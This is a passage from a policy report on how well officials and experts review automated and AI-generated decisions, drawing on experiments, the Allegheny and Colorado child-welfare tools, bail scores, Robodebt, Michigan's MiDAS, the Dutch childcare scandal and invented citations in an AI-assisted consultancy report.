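Wrong suggestions made caseworkers less accurate, though. Gosciak and colleagues compared answers on 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers without a chatbot got 38% of these right, and a wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 percentage points. Most caseworkers without a chatbot answered the easy questions correctly, but a wrong suggestion cut accuracy on them by about two-thirds, so many of the caseworkers who got them wrong probably knew enough to answer correctly. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain.

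The caseworkers also rejected good advice. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau" and suspect that a lack of trust causes it.

The caseworkers had little skill at telling good suggestions from bad, and some were more willing to agree than others. They agreed about as often with poor chatbots as with good ones, and those who had agreed more often in the past were more likely to agree again. Their opinion of the chatbot's accuracy was almost unrelated to its real accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. Years of experience were only weakly related to how well they did.

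These results may make caseworkers look worse than they would in an office. The researchers asked them not to use search engines or other tools, so they couldn't look up a rule as a reviewer normally would. The caseworkers also advise people on a dozen or more programmes, while a government eligibility worker usually knows a few programmes well. About 37% failed an attention check, but Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because caseworkers have many demands on their attention at work too. The trial was easier than real work in one respect, because every caseworker saw a suggestion without having to ask for it. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use of the chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles.

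Reviewers of current models would still see many errors on questions like these. In 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 76.9%, on Vals AI's *public benefits bench*, which tests models on the same food aid programme. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, improved from 36.6% to 68.1% when it could search the web and exchange several messages, a setup closer to how an agent works.

An agent that is about 77% accurate would get about 230 of 1,000 answers wrong. The reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct answers would fix 138 of those errors and introduce about 39 new ones, leaving about 131 wrong answers. This is a large improvement, even though the same reviewer made a very accurate agent's results worse.

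### Officials and advice from an algorithm

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested whether people in the Netherlands trust an algorithm too much. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that it came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in two experiments with citizens (605 and 904 people) or in a third with 1,345 civil servants, so the study found no evidence of automation bias.

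This null result is good evidence that officials don't trust advice more just because it comes from a computer, but much weaker evidence about whether they catch errors. An official who accepts a wrong prediction as readily from a colleague as from a machine shows no automation bias in this design, but still misses the error. The civil servants also took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, when they had unusual reason to distrust algorithms.

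Alon-Barkat and Busuioc studied simple predictions, but newer work on advice also finds that people do not defer more to an AI than to a human. The military cadets whom Kahn and colleagues tested in 2025 changed their answers about equally often for an AI (6.5% of the time) and a human analyst (6.1%). Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that human expertise influenced people more than algorithmic expertise did in experiments on complex judgments. Officials reviewing an agent may therefore miss its mistakes because people find it hard to reject a finished answer from any source that seems competent. If so, telling them to be suspicious of AI would leave much of the cause unaddressed.

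### When a person and an AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to test whether a person plus an AI is always at least as good as either one alone. Many agencies assume so. The paper measures effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

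People with AI did better than people alone, by a medium to large margin (g = 0.64). But they did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by a small margin (g = −0.23). This gap was slightly larger when people chose between fixed options, as in deciding a claim (g = −0.27).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest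 that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

The experiments mostly tested older decision-support tools, and in more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Later evidence from language models fits the pattern. In the Los Angeles trial, caseworkers using chatbots that were at least 96% accurate averaged 76% accuracy, far better than they did alone but far worse than the chatbots.

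Physicians did something similar in a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Fifty physicians diagnosed written cases. Those who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not, a difference that may be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The model is now old, but Sánchez's review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), which covers searches up to August 2026, found no other randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis with AI.

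Results were better in breast screening. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and the reading workload was 44% lower. This is strong evidence that specialists and AI can work well together on a narrow task. But the trial had no AI-only group, so we can't tell from it whether the radiologists improved on the AI's results or made them worse.

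For a benefits office, these findings add to the cost argument against reviewing every ordinary claim. Once an agent handles such claims better than caseworkers do, their review may make decisions worse. Review should help most with edge cases that experts still handle better than the agent. Dropping review altogether would still be risky, however, because the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled measured overall performance, and AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that a good average can hide rare but severe failures.

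### Whether expertise helps

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were about the same age and had attended university. Everyone had to decide from three visible features whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They could change their answer after receiving advice, which might be wrong.

In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These are shares of all the rounds analysed, including those with correct advice, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. In rounds where the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Both groups rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, 44% for cadets and 45% for the public,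 so the cadets seem to have been better at recognising bad advice rather than more resistant to advice in general.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the system advising them as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The public barely distinguished between the two descriptions.

Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't establish that because the two groups differed in other ways. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after language models had become common. The cadets also did better in the practice rounds, with 77% correct compared with 52% for the public. A 22-year-old cadet is also not yet an expert in the way that a caseworker with 20 years on one benefit is.

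Experience reduces specialists' over-reliance on AI but doesn't eliminate it. Sánchez discusses a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from a supposed AI that was sometimes wrong by design. When the AI was right, the least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

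*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. It also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check. An expert reviewing a long file assembled by an agent would therefore be in a difficult position, because checking the file can mean redoing much of the work.

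Experts have also struggled with rare diseases, which are edge cases in medicine. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians diagnosed rare blood disorders, saw a language model's answer and tried again. When the model's answer was misleading, their second attempts were often no better than the first, and sometimes worse. Showing them the model's reasoning did not remove the effect. The estimates are very imprecise, but the result is worrying for agencies that rely on experts to correct the agent's mistakes in unfamiliar cases.

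In a trial reported by Sánchez, a model's wrong advice misled physicians even though they had completed AI literacy training. All of them had the training, so the trial doesn't show whether it made them less likely to be misled.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that the type of participant made no significant difference to how well people and AI worked together, but their relative performance on the task mattered a great deal. This helps explain the mixed results. Being better than the system at the particular judgment seems to help a reviewer more than a job title or general training in AI does. A tax specialist, for example, may be excellent at reviewing ordinary returns but poor at reviewing those that involve foreign trusts.

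### Reliance that builds up before an error

Most experiments last an hour or less, but a caseworker may approve an agent's drafts for months before she sees a serious error, and by then she has good reason to trust the agent.

Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared three kinds of help from a chatbot: instructions for doing the task, the answer alone, and both together. Spatola looked back on the research in 2026 and reported that direct answers, which save the most time at first, were associated with greater reliance later. When the system then gave wrong guidance, people's earlier reliance made them less able to detect even obvious errors.

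That summary gives no effect sizes, so an agency can't use it to predict how much worse its reviewers will get. It does show a weakness in short pilots. Reviewers are most curious and careful in their first weeks with an agent, so a good detection rate from a pilot could be out of date by the time the agency relies on it. Similarly, in Walter's experiment, which he also describes in The Parliament Magazine, people who interacted with an algorithm over several rounds did not learn to disregard its poor recommendations, even when they received an explanation of how it worked.

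Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes as people use an algorithm repeatedly. They propose measuring four effects. In an invented example, caseworkers who first get the AI six months into a trial are 10 points more accurate than colleagues who have never had it, so the immediate effect is +10. Caseworkers who have used it for the whole six months are only 4 points more accurate than those colleagues, so the global effect is +4. The habituation effect is the global effect minus the immediate effect, which is −6. If the agency takes the AI away from the long-time users and they do 5 points worse than colleagues who never had it, the skilling effect is −5.

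An ordinary trial would show only the 4-point gain, and the agency would not know that its reviewers were becoming less careful or losing skill. To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi suggest giving some people the AI throughout, giving others no AI, and having the rest start or stop using it at different times. They show that the common shortcut of randomly turning the AI on or off for each of a person's cases gives biased results when earlier exposure affects later decisions.

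Their method applies directly to systems that give one recommendation and stay the same during the trial. A supplier may update an agent every few months, so an agency would have to keep one version in place for the trial, or accept that some of the apparent change in its staff comes from updates to the agent. The agency would also have to withdraw the agent from some experts for a while, which managers may resist once they depend on its speed.

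### Whether supervising wears down the supervisor

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its human operator gets, so the operator is least prepared to take over when the system fails.

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply this idea to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A reviewer needs to know the field, follow what the agent is doing and habitually look for contrary evidence. She maintains these abilities by doing the work that the agent now does for her. As her judgment weakens, she approves more errors, and if developers train the next version of the agent on her approvals, it may learn to repeat those errors.

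The best-known field evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, software that flags possible growths on the screen raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a 2025 study, doctors' detection rate in examinations without the software fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it routinely.

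A fall of six points is large enough to matter to patients, and it is what we would expect from Bainbridge's argument. But the study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used the software, so a change in patients or workload could have caused some or all of the fall. Sánchez classes the finding as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect, and notes that the evidence doesn't show how large or lasting such losses are.

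Losing the unassisted skill matters much more for someone whose job is to catch the system's mistakes than for a doctor who uses the software for a second opinion, because the reviewer must be able to reach a different answer without its help. For the doctor, the loss may matter fairly little if the software is always available.

Researchers have mainly studied the oversight of agents among programmers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research showing that experienced developers rely on a coding agent's plan to tell them what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also become distant from the code they have to review, which makes even simple problems harder to find and fix. Other users report that approving an agent's steps is tedious. In the study described earlier, 36 people overseeing agents felt about equally confident whether or not they were catching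 the defects. Together, these findings are reasonable evidence that reviewing agents' work is hard and that people take shortcuts.

The evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, aviation and other kinds of automation, and from studies of people using chatbots. It doesn't yet show that supervising an agent makes an expert worse at her field, and the effect in government casework could be better or worse. A doctor using polyp-detection software still carries out the whole examination, while a caseworker who reviews finished drafts no longer gathers the facts or does the calculation, so she may lose more skill. But an expert who takes only referred cases spends her day on difficult claims, which could preserve her judgment even as she gets slower at routine ones.

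The risk is probably greatest for new staff. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out that people who learn a task with an agent may never develop the skills needed to oversee it. A caseworker hired this year might review thousands of drafts without ever deciding an ordinary claim from the beginning. Her office might not notice which skills she lacks until the colleagues who trained on paper files have retired.

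## What happened when officials reviewed automated decisions in practice?

Experiments usually leave out the colleagues, deadlines and records that officials have at work, so it matters how officials have handled real cases. Most of the field evidence concerns scores and fixed rules, because agencies have published little about AI agents. Officials did best when they had their own information about a case and the power to act on it. In the worst failures, the agency had removed officials from the decision or kept them to apply a rule that was wrong.

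### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

When someone reports possible child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker and a supervisor decide whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, they have seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. In the first version, a score of 18 or more out of 20 for a child's predicted risk of entering foster care triggered a "mandatory" flag, though a supervisor could still decline to investigate.

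A software fault made some database queries return zeros, so workers sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used this as a natural test, comparing the two scores across 11,802 reports. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory flag and 57% of those flagged by mistake.

Workers coped better with scores that were too low. Among cases that showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose real score was higher and about 30% of the others. When they investigated a case with an understated score in this range, the county provided services more than half the time, compared with 15% for the rest.

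The workers didn't follow the score blindly, but nothing in the study suggests they noticed the fault. They had heard the call, could check the correct figures in the family's records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. They may have judged each family for themselves and given the score little weight. They declined 43% of the false alarms that carried the mandatory flag, only slightly more than the 34% they declined among all flagged cases. An expert who reviews an agent's draft has similar protection only if she reads the original records and knows how to decide the case without the draft.

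In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that if the county had followed the tool's scores and investigated every child who scored 15 or more, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points. When workers used the tool but made their own decisions, the gap was 9 points.

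The county then told the researchers that they had used the wrong dataset, and sent a corrected one. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the work with the corrected data. The racial gap was 17.9 points for the tool alone and 7.1 points for the workers, so the main finding, that workers reduced the gap, still held.

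The corrected data did not support the earlier finding that the tool alone was more accurate than the workers. In the first analysis, the tool was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. Both analyses measured accuracy against the outcomes the tool predicts, such as foster care placement, which workers told the researchers they were not trying to predict.

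The size of the racial gap also depends on the assumed cut-off. Investigating everyone who scored 15 or more would have meant visiting 58% of children, more than the workers chose to visit in either racial group. If the county had investigated only children with the mandatory flag, it would have investigated 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, according to the corrected data. That gap of 11.7 points is still wider than the workers' gap, but by much less than with the cut-off of 15.

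Interviews suggest how child welfare workers narrowed the racial gap in decisions made with an algorithmic tool. According to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), an account by one of the researchers, workers thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public services or the police. One said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The workers read old records as background to the present complaint, which narrowed the gap even though most were not trying to reduce racial disparities.

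Associated Press' *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* reports that county officials called the research "hypothetical". *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) makes the same objection, because the county never intended to use the tool without people. It compares decisions made with the tool to those workers made before they had it. By that measure, the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations, which had been about 11 points, by 3.3 points. It also roughly halved the racial gap in how often authorities removed children from their homes.

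Two of the three authors belonged to the team that won the contract to build the tool, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Other before-and-after comparisons are less clear. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), which summarises work by Stanford researchers, reports that the gap in investigations fell by 32%, but the change was not statistically significant. In the corrected data that Stapleton and colleagues used, the gap fell only slightly, from 7.8 points before the tool to 7.1 after.

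Much of this dispute comes from asking two different questions. The before-and-after comparison is the right one for a county considering whether to give its workers a score, while Cheng's is more useful for a county considering whether to remove the workers. Cheng's comparison has to be hypothetical because nobody has tried removing them.

### A randomised trial in child protection

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used stronger methods to test a similar score in a Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decided which reports to investigate. The study covered 4,681 children, including those in the comparison group. The teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for a random selection of families, and they did so in at least 73% of decisions about those families.

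Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had the score than among those whose teams did not. Teams with the score made different choices about which families to investigate, in ways the score did not capture, but they did not investigate more families overall or more of the high-scoring children. Their notes mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often, which suggests that the score quickly summarized the family's past and left them more time for the new complaint. Nearly all the benefit came from complicated reports, including those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

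The trial had no group in which the score alone decided, because that was legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills estimate that people using the score would probably have done better than the score alone. The tool's developers led the wider research programme that included the study, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

This is the best evidence so far that officials can add something to an automated assessment, but it may not apply to agents that handle the whole case. Here the computer summarised a family's history and people did the rest. An agent that gathers the facts, weighs them and drafts the decision takes over the work in which these teams seem to have been useful.

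### Judges and risk scores

Courts have used scores for longer, with less evidence of benefit. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a fixed formula uses a person's age and criminal record to recommend either releasing them on a signature or demanding cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from a randomised trial of 1,891 cases. A judge saw the recommendation in about half of them.

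The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 24.5% when the judge had. The recommendation therefore had some influence, but it did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Accuracy here means demanding bail from people who would otherwise miss court or commit a crime, and releasing those who would not.

Measuring this is difficult because nobody can observe how a person who had to post bail would have behaved without that condition. Random assignment partly solves the problem. The two groups of defendants should be alike on average, so the researchers could calculate the difference between the judge's error rates with and without the score, but not either rate itself. For decisions based on the score alone, they could calculate only the highest and lowest error rates that fit the data. They still found that those decisions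 would have required bail unnecessarily more often than the judge's did. Decisions by a language model, Llama 3, were also harsher than the judge's when it was given the same facts. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so this result is poor evidence about current ones.

Judges in another US city did much worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of judges were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of them did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The Dane County data come from a single judge, who may be one of the better ones, and the two studies used different scores. The variation between judges may be the more useful finding for an agency, because an average across all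 its reviewers could hide a few who regularly improve decisions and many who make them worse.

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail, but the assessment's influence faded over time. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examined more than a million criminal cases and found that judges changed how they set bail markedly, but the number of people released before trial rose only slightly. According to The Intercept (2020), releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016 as judges returned to their old habits. Those judges were not necessarily wrong, because missed court dates and crimes before trial had also increased.

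In Kentucky, Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities, but a 2019 paper by the economist Alex Albright, which Cheng and colleagues cite, suggests that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Human discretion seems to have narrowed a racial gap in Allegheny and may have widened one in Kentucky, so an agency can't assume that adding human review makes an automated system fairer.

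In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews this field and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The evidence applies only loosely to agents, because a judge with a score must still hear the case and decide it, while an official with an agent's finished draft can issue it unchanged.

### What an override rate can show

Agencies that publish anything about their reviewers tend to publish how often they override the system. The rates vary enormously.

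| System | What officials received | Share of outputs they did not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, profiling of unemployed people | One of three categories, from a fixed scoring of questionnaire answers | 0.58% |
| Catalonia, RisCanvi prison tool | A score for the risk of reoffending or violence | 3.2% |
| Spain, VioGén domestic violence tool | A score for the risk of further attacks | About 5% |
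| Dane County, bail | A recommendation from a fixed formula | 24.5% |
| Allegheny County, mandatory flags | A flag from a statistical score | 34% |

The Polish figure comes from the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, which studied a system that began sorting people at job centres into three profiles in 2014. The profile determined what help they could get, and those in the third could get very little. Clerks could change the profile but hardly ever did. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* published the Catalan figure in 2021, and the Spanish figure comes from an outside audit by the Eticas Foundation in 2022.

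We would expect a low override rate from a good system with attentive reviewers, but also from a bad system with inattentive ones. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 outputs and override 20 of them, a rate of 2%. In the first office, the system got 25 outputs wrong. The reviewers corrected 18 of these but also overrode 2 correct outputs, which leaves 9 wrong decisions. In the second office, the system got 200 outputs wrong, and the reviewers picked 20 files more or less at random. They corrected 4 errors and overrode 16 correct outputs, which leaves 212 wrong decisions.

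A high override rate is as ambiguous as a low one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a recommendation about which employment programme would suit each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations. Polish clerks using a tool for much the same kind of work accepted almost everything it produced. Neither group's rate shows whether the jobseekers got the right help.

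To tell the two offices apart, an agency would have to find out which outputs were wrong. It could ask experts who have not seen the system's answers to decide a random sample of cases again. The sample would have to include cases where reviewers accepted the output, because those contain all the errors the reviewers missed. The agency could then calculate both the detection rate and the false-override rate. The fault in Allegheny's software accidentally provided a rough version of this test.

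Records that are easier to collect would also help. If reviewers approve a 30-page file in 40 seconds, or never open the attached documents, the low rate probably comes from reviewers not checking the cases. Large differences between colleagues who receive similar cases would be another warning sign. Panoptykon reported that Polish clerks often lacked the time to question a profile, worried about their supervisors' reaction and believed that the computer was more objective. This suggests that review was weak, though it doesn't show how many profiles were wrong. Poland abolished the system in 2019, after the country's Constitutional Tribunal ruled part of its legal basis invalid.

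### Robodebt: the check that disappeared

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed rule to compare the fortnightly earnings that people on benefits had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match, the computer divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as each fortnight's pay.

The rule fails for anyone with uneven earnings. A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and correctly report no income while on benefits. The computer would spread her earnings evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and treat her as having hidden her pay while claiming.

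Before the scheme, compliance officers investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. From 2016 the agency largely left that work to the people it suspected. If they did not respond, or could no longer find payslips from years earlier, the agency could issue a debt based on the average. In its 2021 judgment approving a class action settlement, the Federal Court said that about A$1.76 billion in invalid debts had been raised against roughly 433,000 people.

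Several people noticed the error. Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income this way might be unlawful. A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, raised concerns with the agency's leadership in 2017. That same year, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals began to find that an average could not prove a debt. An appeal against those decisions might have produced a binding ruling, but the agency did not appeal and kept applying the rule to everyone else until late 2019.

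The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. Even if front-line staff had been better at detecting the error, little would have changed, because the experts who found it had no power to stop it. An agent could ask for payslips and might well avoid this mistake. But if managers told it to treat averages as proof, an expert who could correct only one file at a time would, like Taylor, be unable to stop the error.

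### Michigan: wrong with and without people

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, an automated system, in October 2013. It used fixed rules and sometimes spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant multiple-choice questions, often through an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud, with a penalty of four times the disputed amount.

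This case is unusual because the state later reviewed decisions made with and without human involvement. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the computer made alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 findings in which people had some part.

Some of the improvement from 85% to 44% may come from the cases themselves, since the agency did not assign them at random and staff may have handled those with clearer evidence. Even if staff review accounts for all of it, staff still let through thousands of false accusations of fraud. An agency that looked only at the improvement could conclude that human review worked, even though wrongly accused claimants could still face a fourfold penalty.

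Michigan stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in 2015. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

### The Dutch childcare scandal: people at every stage

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a statistical score to pick out childcare benefit applications that might contain errors or fraud. Nationality was one of the factors in the score. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International's 2021 report, *Xenophobic Machines*, found that they received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

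Much of the harm came after the automated step. Officials read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit for a small fault, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of their own contribution. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

An official could therefore check such a file carefully, confirm that the signature was missing, apply the rule as managers and judges understood it, and still ruin the family. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in 2017 that it had acted wrongly and should compensate a group of parents, but her managers did not follow her advice. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the government, parliament and the courts had failed these parents, and the cabinet resigned the next month.

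The score determined who came under suspicion, and it appears to have directed officials towards people without Dutch nationality. But removing the score would have left the repayment rule in place. Similarly, if an AI agent and its reviewers follow the same wrong interpretation, the override rate will look excellent because the reviewers will agree with the agent's mistakes.

### Invented sources that passed review

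Generative AI can invent sources and quotations, an error that older systems could not make. In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from the court case that found a Robodebt debt unlawful.

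Deloitte issued a corrected version of the report in October, disclosed that it had used a language model, and repaid part of its roughly A$440,000 fee. The department said the report's findings and recommendations had not changed. At least two groups, the consultants and the officials who accepted the work, had the chance to check the references, and each may have assumed that the other had done it.

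Two US federal judges had a similar problem that summer. Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi withdrew rulings that contained false quotations or other basic errors after lawyers in the cases complained. In letters published in October 2025, each judge said that a member of his staff had used a chatbot for drafting and that the draft had gone out before the court's usual checks. Both judges were well qualified and had complete authority over the outcome, but the review they relied on had not taken place.

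In all these cases, staff used a chatbot to help them write, and no agent acted on its own. The lesson still applies fairly directly to agents, since one that drafts a refusal can also cite a rule or a medical report that does not exist. Invented sources are among the easier errors to catch, because a clerk or a simple program can look up each source. Recognizing that a draft misreads a real source takes an expert. In both countries, outsiders with specialist knowledge caught the mistakes, but someone who receives a letter about her benefits is much less likely to have a lawyer who will check its citations.

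### Compared with people working alone

These failures don't show that officials would have done better without automation, and agencies often don't know how accurate their staff were before it was introduced. US food aid is an exception, because states review a sample of cases every year. In the 2024 fiscal year, states paid about 10.9% of the money in the wrong amount, mostly as overpayments. Caseworkers decided those claims with the help of conventional software, and some of the errors came from what households reported. If an agent and its reviewers paid 5% in the wrong amount, that would be a large improvement, even though their mistakes might make the news.

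The comparison should cover the type of error as well as the total, because Robodebt repeated one mistake across hundreds of thousands of people. A few false accusations of fraud may do more damage than small overpayments and underpayments, but a payment error rate measures only the money.

Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a statistical score meant to identify welfare applications that needed investigation, and compared it with the city's caseworkers before committing to it. The city hoped the score would be fairer and more accurate than they were. According to a 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, the first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens, so the developers adjusted the data to remove the difference.

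In 2023 the city tried the adjusted version on real applications. The score was again biased, this time wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, so the city ended the project.

Smart Check was a score, so its failure is weak evidence about how well an agent would read the same applications. Amsterdam's method of testing the score against its own caseworkers on live cases is much more applicable to agents. It showed the city that a correction that had worked on old data did not work on new applicants, before the score was in routine use.

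## Can experts provide ethical oversight, and who answers for the result?

Amsterdam found the bias in Smart Check by comparing results for many applicants, which no caseworker could have done from her own files. But a caseworker can notice things the comparison misses, such as that a correct decision is about to leave someone unable to pay the rent. Ethical oversight needs both kinds of check, and people who will answer for the result when the checks fail.

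An accuracy check covers whether the agent got the facts and the sums right. Ethical oversight also covers whether it treated like cases alike, kept any penalty in proportion to the fault, used discretion only for reasons the law allows, and noticed hardship that the rule-makers did not foresee.

Suppose the agent finds that the agency overpaid the warehouse worker by $900 through its own mistake, and proposes to deduct the full amount from her first payment. The figure is right and the rules allow the deduction. A caseworker who sees that she has no other income might spread the deduction over a year, if the law permits it. The caseworker then has to offer the same terms to other applicants in that position, even if their letters are less moving.

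### When the correct answer is unjust

In 2020, after school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used a formula to standardise grades according to each school's past results. About 40% of results came out lower than teachers had predicted, and the EDPS notes that disadvantaged students suffered most. A brilliant student at a school where nobody had recently earned a top grade could be denied one even if the data and arithmetic were correct, and an official who checked her result against the formula would have approved it.

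People who had not designed Ofqual's grading formula had little chance to change it. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how Ofqual applied the formula, and when the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it, Ofqual asked for non-disclosure agreements. The government dropped the grades within days of the first results.

This was a fixed formula, but an agent that follows an unjust rule will produce the same injustice. An agent could also read a teacher's letter and make an exception, but the agency would then have to check whose letters lead to exceptions. Experts can help such a student only if the law lets them depart from the rule, or if someone with the power to change the rule listens to them.

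### What one reviewer cannot see

Unequal treatment is especially hard to find by reviewing claims one at a time. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses 3% of claims from people who write in a second language and 1% of claims from native speakers. A reviewer who sees 100 claims from each group can expect three wrongful refusals in the first group and one in the second.

Three wrongful refusals against one is weak evidence that the true rates differ. If the true rate were 2% for everybody, chance would produce a gap of two or more refusals in over 40% of such samples. If the true rates were 3% and 1%, the reviewer would still have about a 22% chance of seeing no gap or a gap in the opposite direction. These figures also assume that she recognises every wrongful refusal, which few reviewers do.

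Auditors who examine 10,000 claims from each group can expect to find 300 wrongful refusals in one group and 100 in the other. Chance would rarely change that gap of 200 by more than about 40. Because the gap is so wide, 1,000 claims from each group would be enough. Auditors would then expect 30 and 10 wrongful refusals, a difference still well beyond what chance usually produces. They would need to decide only the refusals again. If the agent refuses one claim in five, that means 400 files, or about 133 hours at 20 minutes each. Smaller differences need many more files.

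The audit still depends on experts, because refusal rates alone don't show which refusals were wrong. One group may have a higher refusal rate because more of its members fail a legitimate condition. Auditors also need to know who belongs to which group, and some organisations have tried to prevent discrimination by no longer recording this.

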